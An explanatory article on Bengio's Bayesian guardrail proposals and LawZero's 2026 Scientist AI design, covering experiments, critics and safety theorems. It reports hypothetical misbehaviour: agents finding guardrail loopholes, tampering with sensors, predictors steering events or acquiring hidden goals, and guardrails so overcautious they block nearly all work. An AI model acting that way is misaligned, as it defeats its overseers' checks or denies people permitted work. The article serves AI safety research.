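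With α close to zero, the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, it blocked little and the agent died frequently. At values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than averaging. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3, whose assumptions do not hold in this game, was about as cautious as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a small α.

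The researchers also measured how often the estimated risk was at least as high as the true one. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. When the true chance of an explosion was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated it. A small α avoids this, but because each of the 1,024 patterns starts with the same probability, a 90% guarantee requires α below about 0.0001, which would make the guardrail block nearly everything.

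So the theorems gave no clear practical advantage over simple averaging in this test. The test was also unusually favourable to averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden pattern from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. Extra caution should be most useful when the prior is poor or the network has missed a theory, and the experiment tested neither case.

### Open problems and criticism

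The paper lists overcaution as its first open problem. In *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the February essay, one critic expected the rule to paralyse the AI, because the theory "harm occurs whenever a human would not understand what is going on" would be hard to rule out and would make nearly everything new count as harmful. Another participant pointed out that doing nothing can also cause harm. A more sympathetic reader replied that an AI unfit to take over a burning aeroplane could still invent useful technology, but worried that programmers would keep lowering the caution setting until the AI became useful. The bandit results make this worry more convincing, since the guardrail with a small α was safe mainly because it allowed so little.

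Calculating the posteriors is another open problem. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors agreed that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part and expected Bengio to agree. They described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

Critics on LessWrong doubted that the effort would be worthwhile. Developers can already train several networks from different random starting points and see whether they disagree, which is roughly like drawing a few theories from the posterior. One participant recalled a 2021 DeepMind experiment in which a simple Bayesian method did no better than this. But a few networks can easily miss an unlikely theory. In the worked example, five random draws would miss theory C about 90% of the time. The critics replied that at such low probabilities,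 false alarms would far outnumber genuine warnings. If they are right, calculating the posteriors more precisely will not help much.

The critics' main objection was about how the guardrail would identify harm. Bengio would have the AI consider every plausible interpretation of a text such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He prefers this to having people label examples of harm, because a network could fit the examples without learning the concept. But the guardrail also has to determine whether a theory implies harm in situations that people cannot judge. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it has worked out even when nobody can check the answer. One critic thought that almost all the interesting work was in solving this problem, and that more accurate probabilities would help little.

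Bengio and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, the two theories fit the data equally well, so more data cannot show which is right. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block the first attempt to tamper with the sensors, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm. If tampering succeeds anyway, the new data fit the wrong theory better. Readable theories would be easier to tell apart, but Bayesian inference alone does not make theories readable. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposed getting around the problem by marking verified facts in the training data differently from people's claims.

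The paper also raises the problem of an agent finding loopholes in the guardrail. In practice the guardrail would be a neural network that makes some errors, and an agent searching for rewarding actions may find ones whose risk the network underestimates. More computing power should reduce these errors, but it would also help the agent find them, and none of the theorems shows that the guardrail would improve faster than the agent's search.

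## What LawZero kept and changed, 2025–2026

In February 2025 Bengio and twelve co-authors turned the essays into a research plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Bengio and his co-authors list three ingredients of dangerous agency: intelligence, goals, and the ability to affect the world. They argue that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals, and it can only output probabilities.

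The authors planned for two timescales because nobody knows when agents will become dangerous. In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail. In the longer term, they would train a new system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may also have picked up their goals.

Bengio launched LawZero that June. As Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero*, it grew out of the scientific direction he took in 2023 and described on his blog. LawZero had US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. It will use the money to set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, among other things,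 as Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November 2026 the system was still under construction, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

### How the 2026 design works

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, revised in July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out to prevent implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that a model acquires in training without its designers specifying it. They trace it mainly to imitation of human writing and training on human approval, two causes that Bengio also gave for the 2026 incidents.

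LawZero relabels the training text to deal with imitation. Suppose a company's website says that its pill cures insomnia. An ordinary language model learns to produce more text like this. LawZero's dataset would record only that the website made this claim on a certain date. The claim that the pill works becomes a separate statement, which may be true or false. The central network, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true.

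A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that could explain a record. When someone makes a claim, one of the proposals must be that the claim is true. If a company advertises its pill as a cure, another proposal might be that the company wants to sell pills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of such pills work, and that a company would advertise a cure 95% of the time if its pill worked and 80% of the time if it didn't. The probability that this pill works is then 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.72), or about 12%, so the advertisement raises it by only about 2 percentage points. When a user asks a question, the Explainer can also propose reasons, which the user can read, and the Predictor averages its answer over them.

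The paper specifies what the relabelling must achieve but gives no algorithm. By default, measurements, the results of running code, and proofs count as facts, and everything else counts as a claim. The boundary is unclear in practice. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, while the paper treats published theories as claims but lets the designers mark some scientific statements as facts. The Predictor takes recorded facts as certain, so later evidence can't correct a false statement marked as fact.

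Even a Predictor that doesn't imitate people could learn to steer events. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. To rule this out, training must be consequence-invariant, which means it never rewards the Predictor for its outputs' effects on the world. The developers fix the dataset in advance and score the Predictor only on how closely its probabilities match the posterior for those data. If its answers change the world, the developers may add the result to the dataset for a future version, but they may not use it to adjust or select the current one. A company that released three versions and kept the one its customers liked best would break this rule.

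The paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically. If two futures are equally likely given the past, and they are swapped wherever they appear, training must treat the swapped Predictor exactly as it treated the original. In one example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A Predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still hold the number at zero, since zero is its own mirror image. The condition therefore excludes only some kinds of steering, and the paper leaves open how much protection real-world symmetries provide.

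Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, both if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm | released) − log-odds(harm | withheld) ≥ α

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and α is a threshold that people choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no prediction.

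Because the rule limits how much an answer multiplies the odds, it can block a small increase in the risk of a rare disaster but allow a larger increase when the risk is already high. If the limit is a doubling, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.3% but allows one that raises it from 50% to 60%. The rule also assumes that silence is the safe choice. The authors say cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. One such case would be a doctor waiting to hear whether two drugs interact.

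### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training might still produce a dangerous network by accident, for instance if a goal-seeking process forms inside it. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A Predictor is dangerous if answers that pass its own guardrail would still raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a limit people have set. The definitions of the two factors rely on sorting all possible Predictors into bands with nearly equal training error. Before training, when a network's settings are random, some fraction of the networks in each band would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the fraction within a band.

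Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. At any point in training, the network is in one of the bands, and within each band the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that bound either. The theorem holds for any finite C_bad, however large. If C_bad were a billion in this example, the bound would be 100%, which rules nothing out. The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that C_bad and R_shell are both small.

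For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. To allow this, the chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10^−20,000. They present this calculation as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

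The assumption that errors are independent is the weak point, though, because neural networks generalise. A network that underestimates the harm of flattery in one conversation will probably do so in others. If one blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction could be close to 1% instead of 10^−20,000. The paper argues that such a blind spot would have to survive many consistency checks in training. That is plausible, but it doesn't give a number.

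The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards harm, so it should not systematically favour dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by coincidence. If networks that take a certain shortcut fit the data quickly and also underestimate harm, training will make them more common even though nobody rewarded harm.

The theorem also leaves out the guardrail's cumulative risk. Even with exact probabilities, many answers that each pass the threshold could together cause serious harm, much as small risks added up for the agent in the 2024 bandit experiment. The authors assume that the total risk stays acceptable and suggest giving the system a risk budget to divide among its answers.

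### What changed since the essays

LawZero kept the Bayesian posterior as the target, along with harm thresholds and explanations that people can read. Bengio still expects more computing power to make the system safer. According to an appendix to the 2026 paper, the Predictor's guardrail becomes as good as the ideal one as the Predictor approaches the exact posterior. But this assumes that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask it.

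In 2024 Bengio worried mainly that a network might miss an important theory. The 2026 paper gives no new guarantee against this, because its convergence assumption already includes the premise that serious omissions become rare.

In a more practical change, the network no longer has to write out whole theories of the world. In the 2024 essay, each theory was a program that explained the data. Such theories still define the exact posterior in the 2026 mathematics, but the Predictor only gives probabilities for individual statements, and the Explainer picks out the few statements that matter for a question. This should be much easier to build, but the probabilities may be inconsistent. For example, an imperfect Predictor could give 70% to a statement and 40% to its negation.

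The guardrail's test for harm has also become less strict. In 2024 the guardrail searched for a plausible theory under which an action would be harmful. The February 2025 paper partly kept this idea by proposing to estimate the chance that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. The 2026 guardrail uses the Predictor's estimate of harm, which approximates the average over all theories.

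In the earlier example with theories A, B and C, this average is 1.97%, although the chance of harm under theory C is 90%. The new threshold partly compensates for the averaging. If the risk without the action is 0.1%, the action multiplies the odds of harm by about 20, so a strict guardrail would block it. If the risk without the action is 1%, the odds only double. Given the results of the bandit experiment, the simplification is reasonable, at least until someone tests harder cases.

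The safety theorem also addresses a different problem. The 2024 theorems assumed exact posteriors and dealt with honest error, where the AI's best estimate of a risk is too low. The 2026 theorem uses the exact posterior as the standard and deals with hidden goals that make a network depart from it. If the data are so poor that even the exact posterior misses a danger, a Predictor that also misses it still counts as safe. A complete safety case would need both kinds of theorem, but the 2024 kind led to severe overcaution.

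In May 2023 Bengio wanted people to take all the actions, but he now accepts agents under certain conditions. In the new design, code around the Predictor, called a scaffold, can search databases, run programs and even consult an untrusted agent, and the guardrail checks the output. The whole system may then be an agent, but its goals would be in code that people can inspect.

### Objections and LawZero's replies

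Nobody has measured C_bad or R_shell, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They suggest training many networks from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. This search could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous networks, but finding few would not prove the claim. The test matters most at low error, where training is supposed to end, but it is also hardest there. A random network almost never starts with such low error, so ordinary sampling would reveal little about networks in that range. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics that might help.

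The paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper on 2 July, describes the experiments as proposals. One would check whether a Predictor answers a reworded question the same way, and another whether it separates "X is true" from "someone said X" on topics where its training data contain mostly claims. The authors also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on relabelled data, which could give early evidence of whether the method improves safety and reasoning.

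The second test bears on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "a well-informed person would say X". The authors reply that the phrase has to fit measurements, proofs and claims from many sources at once, so a distorted meaning should fit worse. This is convincing where measurements are plentiful. It is less convincing for the harms of a new technology, which a guardrail has to assess, because the data on them are mostly people's opinions.

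A network may also contain information that it cannot put into words. The authors acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have solved it. They argue that hidden information becomes dangerous only if it leads to many coordinated underestimates of harm, which are unlikely under the theorem. This argument depends on factors in the bound that have not been measured.

Critics also expect the approach to arrive too late, as Wiblin noted in his interview with Bengio. LawZero's answer is its two-track plan of 2025, since a guardrail made from an existing language model could be ready much sooner. But that guardrail would lack the main advantage of the new design, because the underlying model would already have learned to imitate people.

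The resources the system would need are uncertain. The 2026 paper argues that a Predictor could match the predictive abilities of a language model with the same architecture, data and computing power, but it presents this as an engineering requirement that nobody has tested. The design also requires relabeling the data. In use, each answer needs at least three estimates: the answer itself, the risk of releasing it and the risk of withholding it. The Explainer requires more computation on top of these.

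In the February 2025 paper, Bengio and his co-authors hoped that an AI that had learned the basic laws of the world could generate its own training examples, so that less data would have to be collected. Go works this way. Its rules fit on a page, although playing well takes a large network, and a computer that has the rules can generate unlimited practice games. But programmers gave the Go systems the rules, and the co-authors admit that this approach has worked less well when the AI has to learn them. They also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with the companies whose agents it wants to make safe.

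Those companies are building agents because customers want work done. LawZero replies that a Predictor inside a scaffold could do such work while the Predictor itself remains without goals. Putting the goals in readable code is better than leaving them hidden in a network. But the code may contain only the instruction "find the best plan and carry it out", which leaves the important decisions to the AI's plan. The February 2025 paper warned that asking even a Scientist AI for plans could bring back dangerous subgoals, and it relied on guardrails to catch them. The 2026 theorem does not cover agents built on the Predictor, which LawZero describes as a direction of its current research.
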